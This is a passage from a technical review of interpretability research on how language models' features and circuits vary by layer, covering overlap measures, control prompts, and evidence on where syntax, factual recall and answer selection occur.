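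Feature splitting also hides overlap. If a dictionary divides the concept of comparison among four features, each of which covers a quarter of the prompts, none will reach a threshold of 50%. The consensus set will be empty even though the model represents comparison on every prompt. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts further, so overlap figures from different dictionaries aren't directly comparable. The analogy study's dictionary has 16,384 features per layer, while a cross-layer transcoder for the same model has about 2.5 million features over 26 layers, or roughly 96,000 per layer.

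A count of features also ignores how active each one is, and sometimes the information is in those activation strengths. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the model's activations. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, a probe correctly classified about 80% of reviews as positive or negative. Which features were present explained only about 8% of the variation in that probe's score. Two categories could therefore have nearly the same features and still be easy to tell apart.

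### Why chance is the wrong baseline

A common way to show that overlap means something is to compare it with what random features would give. This is far too easy to pass. Suppose a layer's dictionary has 16,384 features and 60 of them are active on each prompt. If those 60 were random, two prompts would have $60^2/16{,}384 \approx 0.22$ features in common on average. For five prompts, the expected number of features in all five is

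$$16{,}384 \times \left(\frac{60}{16{,}384}\right)^5 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

Even with a threshold of three prompts out of five, the expected number of shared features is only 0.008. A single shared feature would exceed this baseline, and five unrelated English sentences would surely share more than one, if only because they all contain common words.

A better baseline accounts for how often each feature is active. If feature $f$ is active on a fraction $q_f$ of all prompts, the expected number of features active in all of $n$ unrelated prompts is $\sum_f q_f^n$. Forty features that are each active on 98% of prompts would contribute about 36 to a five-prompt core, even if none were related to the category. This baseline still doesn't account for features shared because of the template, since ordinary text rarely has the same frame in every sentence.

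The right control is a set of prompts with the same template but a different category. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a control might be "The colour of the box containing apples is", which keeps the template and most of the function words but removes the geography. Features that recur in both sets probably respond to the template, while those that recur only in the original set may respond to the category.

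The threshold for the controls should be lower than the one for the category. Otherwise, a feature that is in 80% of the category's graphs and 75% of the control graphs will count as specific to the category because it narrowly missed the control cutoff. Comparing the two percentages directly is safer.

The number of prompts matters here too. Suppose there are five category prompts and five controls. A feature that appears in half of all graphs regardless of category has a one in 1,024 chance of appearing in the graphs for all five category prompts and none of the controls. Among a thousand such features, about one will look perfectly specific to the category by luck. With 20 prompts on each side, this problem practically disappears.

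Subtracting the controls removes features that aren't specific to the category but that the model may still need. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found that a small set of very frequently active features in the last layers largely determines which language a model writes in. By intervening on these features, they could suppress one language and substitute another. Subtracting a control in the same language would remove all of these features. This is reasonable for studying what is specific to analogies, but it doesn't mean the features do nothing.

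### An invented example

Suppose a researcher traces 20 prompts from one category and 20 controls with the same template, and looks at three layers:

| Layer | Active features per prompt | Shared across the category | Also shared across controls | Category-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 8 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The raw counts peak at layer 0, with 40 shared features, but 38 of these also recur in the controls, so nearly everything at layer 0 comes from the template. Subtracting the features that recur in the controls moves the peak to layer 8, which has seven features left, compared with two at layer 0. Without this subtraction, the category-specific work would seem to happen mostly in the early layers rather than later.

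Layers also differ in how many features are active, which affects how many can recur. Dividing by the number of active features gives a rate:

| Layer | Shared features as a share of active ones | Category-specific features as a share of active ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 8 | 20% | 14% |
| 20 | 40% | 20% |

The rate of sharing is the same at layers 0 and 8, although the counts differ by a factor of four. By either rate, the peak moves to layer 20.

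Rates aren't always better than counts. Layer 20 has the highest specific rate because of two features, and if one of them were noise, the rate would fall to 10%, below that of layer 8. A count is better for showing where most of the category-specific features are, while a rate shows how much of a layer's activity is specific to the category. Readers need both, and the number of active features per layer is easy to report.

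### Features without a single layer

Counting features by layer assumes that each feature belongs to one layer. That is true of per-layer transcoders, but a cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a 26-layer model, a feature that reads from layer 3 can write to 23 layers. Graphs and tables usually list it under layer 3 because it reads from there, but it might have most of its effect at layer 20.

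A profile of cross-layer features therefore shows where information first becomes available, not where the model uses it. A feature counted as "early" could contribute directly to choosing the answer. One could check for this by dividing each feature's influence among the layers it writes to and plotting a second profile. If the two profiles were very different, it would be hard to defend the usual division into early, middle and late stages.

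It isn't obvious whether using a per-layer transcoder raises or lowers the rate of sharing in later layers. Because it learns the same information again at every layer, it adds prompt-specific features for a city, which lower the rate, and shared features for the template, which raise it. The net effect depends on which information persists through the layers.

### The same question about different things

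The most detailed layer-by-layer measurements of overlap come from Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their main aim was to group features automatically, but they also measured how much the graphs for similar questions overlap. They used Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder, and kept enough features to account for 95% of each graph's influence, typically 200 to 700 of them. The questions came from four domains, and all required two steps of factual recall. The table gives the average Jaccard index within each domain:

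| Domain | Question asks for | All layers | Early | Middle | Late | Early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | capital of the state containing a city | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 | 1.85 |
| Books | author of the book with a character | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 | 1.89 |
| Products | founder of the company behind a product | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 | 3.02 |
| Paintings | first name of a painting's painter | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 | 1.43 |

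In the USA domain, an index of 0.465 means that two graphs share roughly 63% of their features. In every domain, overlap is lower in the late layers than in the early ones. Birardi and Paulo conclude that early layers contain structural features that the model reuses for every entity, while late layers contain features for particular entities. Paintings is a partial exception, since its overlap is slightly higher in the middle layers than in the early ones. Birardi and Paulo can't explain this, but suggest that the small sample and the domain's many error nodes may be responsible.

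They describe this as a test of whether features survive rewording, and wrote five differently worded prompts for each entity. But the 1,592 pairs they compared are exactly the number of possible pairs of different entities within the domains. The 50 entities in the USA domain, for example, make 1,225 pairs. The table therefore seems to show how much one entity's features overlap with another's, and it doesn't show how much of a single entity's set would survive rewording.

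The shared wording would also produce roughly this early-heavy pattern. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", every token before "Dallas" has the same activations as in the Oakland version. Early layers can influence the answer through features at any of these positions. In the last layers, only features at or near the end of the prompt can affect the answer, and those come after the city. So overlap would fall with depth even in a model without separate stages for structure and content.

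If this explanation is right, overlap in early layers should tend to be lower when the entity comes near the start of the prompt, because less of the prompt comes before it. The template for Books puts the character's name first, and its early overlap is much lower than that of USA or Products, where the entity comes near the end. Paintings doesn't fit, since its entity also comes late but its early overlap is the lowest. A direct test would be to count only the features at positions after the entity and check whether the early layers still overlap more.

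The size of the decline also depends on the measure. Birardi and Paulo computed how much of each graph's influence belongs to the scaffold, their term for features that are in both graphs and that their method gives the same name in both. In the USA domain, the scaffold has 74.6% of the influence up to layer 5 and 16.3% from layer 16 onwards, a ratio of 4.6, compared with 1.85 for the Jaccard index. For Books, the scaffold's share falls from 39.7% to 4.3%, a ratio of more than 9.

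One reason for the steeper decline is that the scaffold excludes shared features whose names change. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have 148 features in common. Of these, 119 keep their names and 29 don't, including 15 that go from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". Because these 15 features appear in both graphs, they probably promote something the two answers have in common, such as being the name of a city, rather than Austin specifically. The Jaccard index counts them as shared, but the scaffold measure doesn't. Since features of this type occur in the later layers, those layers look much more entity-specific by the scaffold measure. In the Books domain, the scaffold shrinks further because the method gave unrelated names to about 40% of the shared features, an error Birardi and Paulo attribute mostly to trouble recognising literary names.

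Dallas and Oakland are also an unusually similar pair. Their Jaccard index is 0.56, which Birardi and Paulo place at about the 93rd percentile for the USA domain. This matters because much of the intuition about shared circuits comes from this one comparison.

### Different concepts

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* measured overlap between categories. Its graphs trace what lets a probe read a concept at a given layer, rather than what makes the model choose a word. The paper compared the graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, the two most closely related concepts in the study, for every combination of layers where the probes could read them.

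The reasoning and truthfulness graphs overlapped noticeably only when both probes read from early layers (up to about 7) or both from late layers (from about 16), and even then the Jaccard index stayed below 0.07. The graphs shared fewer than about 40 features per prompt, while by the final layers roughly 460 features appeared only in the reasoning graph and about 250 only in the truthfulness graph. By comparison, graphs for the same prompt and concept at adjacent layers reached a Jaccard index of about 0.9 from roughly the middle of the model.

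The layers here are where the probes read the model, not necessarily where the shared features are. A graph for a probe at layer 20 can include features from any layer up to that point, so the overlap between two late graphs might consist entirely of layer-0 features. The result therefore doesn't show that the two concepts share their early and late stages but not their middle. To see how sharing varies with depth, one would need to sort the shared features by their own layers.

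Graph size probably also explains part of the pattern. A graph for a probe at layer 3 can only contain features from the first few layers, while a graph for a probe at layer 20 can include features from many more. The highest possible Jaccard index falls as the sizes diverge, which limits the overlap between early and late graphs. Size doesn't explain why overlap is also low when both probes are at middle layers. That may reflect a real difference between the concepts or just a difference between their datasets. The truthfulness prompts are short statements about things like cities and translations, while the reasoning prompts are questions.

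The small overlap is evidence against the simple hypothesis that all categories use the same large early circuit and differ only later. If they did, even late graphs should have many features in common. But without prompts that share a template, it's hard to tell how much, if any, of the difference between truthfulness and reasoning comes from the concepts.

### The same meaning in different languages

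Translation keeps the meaning and changes nearly all the words, which reverses the design used by Birardi and Paulo. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active anywhere in each version. For every pair of languages and every layer, they computed the Jaccard index between the features active in a paragraph and those active in its translation. They did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which is a good baseline because it shows how much overlap comes from the languages alone.

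Many features in the middle of the model were active on both versions of the text, while those near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did, especially when the languages had different alphabets. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku's proportion was more than twice the smaller model's. These counts are of active features, not features in pruned graphs, so they show what the model represents on both texts but not whether it uses those representations.

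To test whether the model uses the shared features, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the prompts about the opposite of "small". They replaced the antonym features, which are in the middle layers, with synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the right language for all three prompts. They had to set the new features to six times their normal activity, well outside the usual range, but the effect began at about four times in every language. Replacing the features for the size of "small" with features for the heat of "hot" also worked across languages. In this case, the overlap in the middle layers reflects something the model uses, though one step in the mechanism runs through attention patterns, which the graphs don't show.

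Harrasse and colleagues found a similar profile in much smaller models, using a different measure. They trained models with 12 layers on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. For each feature, they computed the fraction $p_l$ of its activity in each language and then the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

which they scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. The average, weighted by how often features are active, was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The same pattern appeared for every mixture of languages, for a model trained without English (with a peak at layers 5 and 6), and for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model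 from Meta. It didn't appear in models with only four layers, where all the layers had similar scores.

Entropy is a weaker test than translation because it measures only whether a feature is active about equally often in several languages, not whether it responds to the same meaning in each. A feature for digits or quotation marks could score close to 1. Still, the two methods give profiles of a similar shape, even though the models are very different in size.

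Harrasse and colleagues also found that their tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often broke Arabic words into small fragments, even though they had trained it on equal amounts of each language. The first layers, up to about layer 3, then had to put the words back together. This could affect profiles within one language too. The early layers may have to do more of this work for a category with many rare names or technical terms than for one built from common words, and the difference would be little evidence of how the model reasons in either category.

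### What the prompts hold constant

These profiles seem to conflict, with one peaking early and another in the middle, but the studies asked different questions:

| Comparison | Held constant | Varied | Where overlap is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo, pairs of entities | type of question and much of its wording | entity and answer | early layers, except in Paintings |
| Lindsey and colleagues, translations | meaning | nearly all the words | middle layers |
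| Harrasse and colleagues, five languages | the model and its features | language and content | middle layers |

A simple explanation fits all three. Features near the input mostly follow the words of the prompt, features near the output mostly follow the words the model is about to produce, and features in between are more abstract. Overlap is then highest in the layers whose features follow what the prompts have in common. These are the early layers when the prompts share a template but have different answers, and the middle layers when they share a meaning but are in different languages.

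If this account is right, a researcher could move the peak by rewriting the prompts while keeping the category the same. For questions about the capital of the country containing Lyon, Marseille or Nice, the answer is always Paris, so features in late layers should overlap much more than in the USA domain, where nearly every answer is different. Varying the wording as well should reduce the overlap in early layers.

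This account may not always hold. It predicts that Ameisen and colleagues' twelve "during" prompts share features in late layers, but the prompts had no feature in common. Feature splitting might explain this, but it might also explain the lack of late overlap in other studies. Low overlap in late layers would then be weak evidence that the features there are specific to each prompt.

Depth profiles can still reveal something about the model when what the prompts share isn't visible in the text. In the translation result, an English paragraph and its Chinese translation have almost no tokens in common, so the features they share in the middle layers must respond to something other than shared tokens. An early peak among prompts with the same template is much less informative, because identical words would produce it anyway.

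To find which layers contain a category's own features, researchers would need to vary the template, the entities and the answers separately, and check whether the peak stays in the same layers.

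## Syntax and domain knowledge in early and middle layers

How shared features are distributed across layers depends heavily on the prompts, so the idea that early layers handle syntax and middle layers hold knowledge needs other evidence. Researchers have tested it with other methods, such as training probes on each layer, blocking attention between words, and deleting layers or heads. The results show that layers at different depths do somewhat different work, but the studies disagree about which layers contribute knowledge. Much of the causal evidence also concerns a few heads or MLP blocks rather than a whole band of layers.

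### Where probes find syntax

The belief that syntax comes before meaning owes a lot to work on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT fills in missing words and, unlike Gemma-2-2B, uses the words on both sides of the gap. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested at what depth probes could read eight kinds of linguistic information from BERT's layers. These included parts of speech, constituents (phrases), grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They kept BERT's weights fixed so that the model couldn't rearrange its layers to suit the probes.

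They measured depth in two ways. One was to give a probe a weighted average of all the layers, let training choose the weights, and see which layers got the most. The other was to train a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and record the gain in score $\Delta_\ell$ from adding layer $\ell$. The expected layer is then

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

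If layer 1 adds six points, layer 2 adds three and layer 10 adds one, the expected layer is 2.2, even though the hardest examples need layer 10.

By both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The weights for syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers, while those for semantic tasks spread across most of the network.

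In these results, syntax comes before meaning on average, but it isn't concentrated in the early layers. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow shortcuts that work for easy cases. For example, 89% of the part-of-speech labels were correct before the first layer, based on the word alone.

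Individual sentences can also reverse the usual order, in which probes identify what kind of thing a word names before they identify its semantic role. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers classified Toronto as a place. The classification changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing getting "smoked", so the semantic role helped to determine what kind of thing the word named.

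As Tenney and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can't show how the model uses a piece of information. A part of speech may be readable at layer 8 because the model uses it there, or only because nothing has overwritten it since layer 2. Each probe reads a layer's full activation at the relevant words, so their results do apply to whole layers, but they show only what information is available in a layer.

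### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either deleted one layer of a model, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, two older open families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each altered model's predictions on ordinary text with the original model's. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy.

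That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the models' predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Both interventions did little damage in the layers in between, and swapping did less than deleting.

From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages:

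1. Detokenization: the first layers combine nearby tokens into whole words and names.
2. Feature engineering: until about halfway, the model builds features of the context but makes little progress towards a particular next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: after the midpoint, many components together turn those features into candidate next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities.

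Attention heads provide evidence for detokenization beyond the deletion experiments. Heads in early layers attend more to the five preceding tokens than later heads do. In one Pythia model, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. But joining the pieces of a word isn't grammatical syntax. Lad and colleagues put the shift from syntactic to semantic features inside the second stage, so their scheme doesn't assign syntax and knowledge to separate ranges of layers.

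Their own evidence for feature engineering is mostly negative. They applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, a method known as the logit lens, and found that the intermediate predictions hardly approached the final one in these layers. They rely on other researchers' probing, patching and model-editing work for the claim that these layers build up knowledge.

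Swapping adjacent layers does little damage, which is evidence against sharp boundaries. If layer 9 needed the finished output of layer 8, reversing their order should do serious damage. But a swap moves each layer by only one place, so it doesn't show that layer 5 could do its work after layer 20. Deleting a single layer may also do little harm even if the model needs the group it belongs to, because neighbouring layers may do overlapping work. To test whether a band of layers is essential for syntax, one would have to remove the whole band and measure syntax specifically.

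The 72–95% figure is also an average over ordinary text. A model could keep 90% of its predictions and still lose most of its factual recall, because questions about capitals are a tiny part of that text. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that particular kinds of token, such as those involved in factual recall, probably go through their own sequence.

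*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) supports this last warning in somewhat larger models. It covers ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reports that only a sparse part of each network does the effective computation on a given input. Different models distributed this computation similarly for similar inputs, but processing rarer words used more of the network.

### What the weights show

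Another way to compare layers is to look only at the model's weights, which avoids the choice of prompts altogether. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for the MLP neurons of 12 models, including Gemma-2-2B, the model in the analogy study. In most of these models, a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is

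$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream and Swish is a function that lets positive values through and mostly blocks negative ones. (The Gemma models use a similar function.) The neuron detects the directions $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ and writes in the direction $w_{\text{out}}$.

Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between the direction each neuron detects ($w_{\text{in}}$) and the direction it writes ($w_{\text{out}}$). A clearly positive value means the neuron strengthens the direction it detects, which they call enrichment, and a clearly negative value means it weakens that direction, which they call depletion. In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. They hypothesize that enrichment neurons carry out what Lad and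 colleagues call feature engineering, and that depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening.

This is good evidence that MLP blocks behave differently at different depths, though the median doesn't show how any single neuron behaves or what the neurons enrich. A neuron that strengthens "plural noun" could have a similar cosine to one that detects "Ireland" and writes the related concept "Dublin", even though the first deals with syntax and the second with knowledge.

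### Where a fact comes from

Factual recall is a more direct test of whether middle layers hold knowledge, because it's clear which fact the model needs. For example, a model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied about 1,200 such prompts in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. It included only prompts that the model completed correctly.

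To test when information reaches the last position, where the model produces its answer, they first stopped that position from attending to chosen words over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words ("is owned by") reduced it by 35–45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. Information about the relation, here ownership, therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

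Meanwhile, the model builds up information about the subject at the subject's position. Geva and colleagues applied the output step to the vector there, took the top 50 tokens, and measured what share were among the distinctive words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they cancelled the MLP outputs at that position in ten consecutive early layers, the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%.

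This is causal evidence for a band of layers, or at least for its MLP half. However, the drop was in the amount of information in the subject's vector, not in the model's accuracy. The output step also translates intermediate vectors only approximately, especially in early layers.

The model still has to pick one attribute out of many. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the top token in at least one layer's attention output was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. This happened mostly in the upper layers. In 30.2% of the cases where attention supplied the answer, a head's own weights encoded the link between subject and answer. About 150 heads encoded such links, most of them in layers 24 to 45. Some of the knowledge is therefore in attention heads in the second half of the model and some in early MLP blocks.

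Geva and colleagues also tested whether the later step depends on the earlier one. They gave the upper attention heads the subject's vector from an early layer, before the MLP blocks had enriched it. Attention then supplied the answer up to 50% less often.

Models don't always retrieve facts this way, however. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which respond mostly to what the question asks for rather than to its subject. On a question about a country's capital, such a head might promote many capital cities at once. The paper defines relation heads as those for which the relation words contribute more than ten times as much as the subject to the head's direct effect on the output. Replacing the outputs of the top relation heads with those from another prompt didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that the heads don't depend on the subject even indirectly.

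The model can therefore add a general push towards capitals to a specific push towards the right one. They don't have to happen in sequence, although a depth profile could make them look like successive stages. Preliminary results in *Summing Up the Facts* suggest that relation heads in larger models are less independent of the subject.

### Phases along the text

The link between depth and stage is even weaker in longer answers. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies how Gemma2-9B, which has 42 layers, answers questions such as "Can Harry Potter book a flight on Asiana Airlines?". The model wrote out its steps, starting with the fact that Harry Potter is fictional, and then answered no.

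They describe three phases:

1. Subject augmentation and broadcasting: at the subject's name, the model adds related attributes such as "wizard" and "fictional", and passes them on to later positions, including the end of the question.
2. Object retrieval and reranking: just before writing "fictional", attention heads retrieve several attributes and MLP blocks favour the one that fits the question.
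3. Conclusion fusion and generation: at the end of its answer, the model combines the earlier information into a conclusion.

These phases are ordered more by position in the text than by layer. Every token passes through all 42 layers, so each phase can use the full depth of the model. At Harry Potter's name, the MLP blocks at layers 7 and 32 both have many features for the relevant attributes. When the model is about to write "fictional", information about the attributes appears at around layer 26, and the MLP block at layer 37 strongly favours the correct attribute. Counting features per layer across both positions would place knowledge in early, middle and late layers.

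To check their account, Wang and colleagues disabled the ten most important attention heads one after another, which reduced the probability of the predicted word by 30% to 60%. Disabling ten random heads reduced it by at most 2%. Disabling the MLP block at layer 37 reduced the probability of the chosen attribute by 42%, and disabling the one at layer 20 of Llama2-7B reduced it by 52%. Each MLP test disabled only half of one layer, and the head tests disabled only ten heads, so neither supports a role for a whole band of layers. The random-head comparison also doesn't extend to MLP blocks, because they are much larger than heads.

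They also added a feature direction for the correct knowledge at layer 37, which corrected 93% of the failures. In one case, the model rejected Persephone as a consultant to a landscape architect because it associated her with the underworld, and adding a direction related to deities or nature shifted it towards her association with spring. Intervening at layer 37 can therefore change which fact the model uses. But someone had to choose the direction for the correct fact, so part of the improvement comes from information supplied by that choice.

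The phases also depended on the type of question. Subject augmentation was less prominent in two other sets of commonsense questions, presumably because those questions already contained the facts. If so, two categories could have different early and middle layer profiles simply because one requires the model to recall more.

### Separating recall from reasoning

If recall and reasoning used different layers, disabling one set should harm one ability and spare the other. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report this pattern. They place recall in the early layers (0–6), mixed activity in the middle (7–16) and reasoning in the later layers (17–27). After identifying the layers, heads and neurons that seemed to specialise in one task, they disabled them:

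| What they disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

This design is much better than counting features because it tests both abilities and includes a random control, but the evidence is thin. The dataset has only 60 questions, 30 for each ability, so a 15% drop is four or five questions and a 2% change is less than one. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. The conclusion lists the other two families as future work.

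Their own list of specialised layers also conflicts with the division by depth. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall were 3–6, 8–15, 17, 19 and 25. Two of the three reasoning layers are near the start, and recall layers extend almost to the end. Since the disabled components came from many depths, the ablation supports some separation between units but not between early and late layers.

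The recall and reasoning questions may also differ in ways other than the ability they test. A typical recall question was "What is the capital of France?". Some of the reasoning questions were linguistics puzzles, which require the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. Others included the answer, such as one that states that France is in Europe and then asks which continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues report that 74% of attention heads and about a third of MLP neurons behaved differently on the two tasks. Differences in the texts themselves are a likely reason that so many units differed.

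They also recorded activity only at the final token of each question. According to Geva and colleagues, much factual recall happens earlier in the text, at the subject, so this measurement would miss it.

Studies disagree about layers partly because they define knowledge and reasoning differently. In Gemma2-9B, the attribute "fictional" becomes visible at around layer 26 of 42, about 62% of the way through the model. The layers that Fartale and colleagues associate with reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B start at almost the same relative depth. Wang and colleagues describe this step as retrieving a fact, though they also treat it as part of commonsense reasoning. Completing an analogy such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to" requires both a relation and a fact, so we can't predict from either study's categories which layers should contain its features.

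### Heads for abstract rules

The ABA and ABB patterns in Yang and colleagues' rule task require no factual knowledge. In Llama3-70B, transferring information about the rule between prompts had its earliest effect in the early layers, at the third token of each complete example. The rule first becomes visible at this token, which repeats either the first token (ABA) or the second (ABB). This early effect would be unexpected if reasoning happened only in deeper layers.

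The attention patterns mostly fit the account in which early heads abstract, intermediate heads predict and late heads retrieve. The early heads attended from the third token to the earlier token that matched it. The intermediate heads attended from the end of the prompt to the ends of the complete examples, and the late heads attended to the token the model should repeat.

Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads in order of their estimated importance for each stage, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they ablated the least important heads in the same layers, and had to remove almost all of the heads before the probability fell as far. Because both sets came from the same layers, depth alone can't explain the difference. Particular heads carry out each stage, and most of the others in those layers contribute little to this task. However, randomly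 chosen heads would have been a stricter control than the lowest-scoring ones.

Across all heads, scores for the intermediate role had a correlation of 0.82 with scores for producing function vectors, which are compact representations of a task that a model infers from examples. This gives some reason to expect that intermediate heads are partly reused across tasks. The correlation with scores for ordinary induction heads, which copy earlier text, was only 0.13, so the intermediate heads are not simply induction heads. Their abstraction is imperfect, since the outputs of both the early and the intermediate heads still carried some information about the specific tokens.

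Models can solve such a task without these three stages. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* describes small transformers that learned it from scratch. They developed abstraction heads in the first layer, but no induction or retrieval heads in later layers. Instead, the vector at the final position held the two possible answers in separate parts, and successive layers rotated the vector, depending on the rule, until the right answer was in the part that determines the output.

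The training data affected whether an abstract mechanism developed at all. To measure this, the researchers took the average activation at the third token under each rule, $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$, and swapped one for the other:

$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

They then counted how often the model switched to the answer for the opposite rule. With 200 training examples, the model almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. A model that had learned two rules with a vocabulary of 100 tokens switched only 5% of the time, even though it solved new problems correctly. With ten rules and the same vocabulary, the rate was 95%. Even networks with MLP layers but no attention showed the same signs of abstraction.

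Two models can therefore give the same answers in different ways, and their training data can cause the difference, so stages found in one model need to be tested again in another.

### Why layers might divide the work

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives a possible explanation for why depth becomes organised. Parley trained small transformers to predict the last word of sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar has three levels with eight symbols each, and every symbol expands into two or three symbols at the next level, down to the words. Since Parley knew the full structure of every sentence, he could calculate how well a model should do with a given amount of grammatical knowledge.

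The difficulty is that the same words can group in different ways. Let $v = 8$ be the number of symbols, and let $f = 1/4$ be the share of possible combinations that the grammar allows. Given the two words before the last one, about $vf = 2$ final words fit a three-word group. If every group had three words, the lowest loss a model could achieve from this information would be

$$\ln(vf) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

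When groups can have two or three words, the local context doesn't determine which rule applies, and the loss rises by about $(1-f)\ln 2 \approx 0.52$. Models trained on mixed groups leveled off near this higher loss at first. To improve further, they had to use more of the sentence to work out the grouping.

The best possible procedure for this, the inside–outside algorithm, has two passes. The inside pass starts from the words and works upwards, computing the probability of each stretch of words given each hidden symbol that might have produced it. The outside pass works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out groupings that looked right only locally. A model that approximates this procedure might be expected to represent the most abstract structure about halfway through its layers and then return to specific words.

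That is roughly what Parley found. Early in training, only the first few layers contributed to the prediction. Later, in models with 6 and 12 layers, probes could read the most abstract hidden symbol from about the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the last word improved gradually through the second half of the layers. When every group had three words, a three-layer model developed a simpler arrangement, in which each layer added one level of the grammar. The arrangement therefore seems to depend on the data, though the two cases also differ in the number of layers.

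The result fits the translation experiments, in which the middle layers shared the most features between languages. But it doesn't fit the idea that early layers handle syntax and middle layers handle domain knowledge, because the artificial grammar contains no facts about the world and the middle layers represent its deepest syntax. Early layers may handle the syntax that involves recognising nearby words, while middle layers work out the structure of a whole sentence.

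Parley's evidence for the internal arrangement also comes from probes, so it doesn't yet show that the second half of the model uses the abstract symbol in the middle. One could test this by replacing that symbol's representation with one from another sentence and checking whether the predicted last word changes as the grammar requires.

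## Answer selection in late layers

In the staged reading, the late layers select the answer. This could mean four different things, which are easiest to tell apart in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers (A) yellow, (B) grey, (C) blue and (D) pink. The model may have to do all of the following:

- Choice: settling on yellow rather than another colour.
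- Binding: finding the letter that goes with yellow.
- Promotion: raising the logit of the token "A", so that the model writes it.
- Sharpening: making the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which token is most likely.

Late layers matter to an account of reasoning mainly if they select the answer. A model could instead select yellow halfway through its layers and use the rest to find the matching letter and output it. An open question, such as the one about Dallas, doesn't require binding, but the other three operations are still easy to confuse.

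### Why the last layers promote tokens

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, treat the logits as a sum over the model's components:

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big[ m_\ell + \sum_i h_\ell^i \Big]$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^i$ is the output of that layer's $i$th attention head, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into one score per token, and RMS is the scaling factor of the final normalisation.

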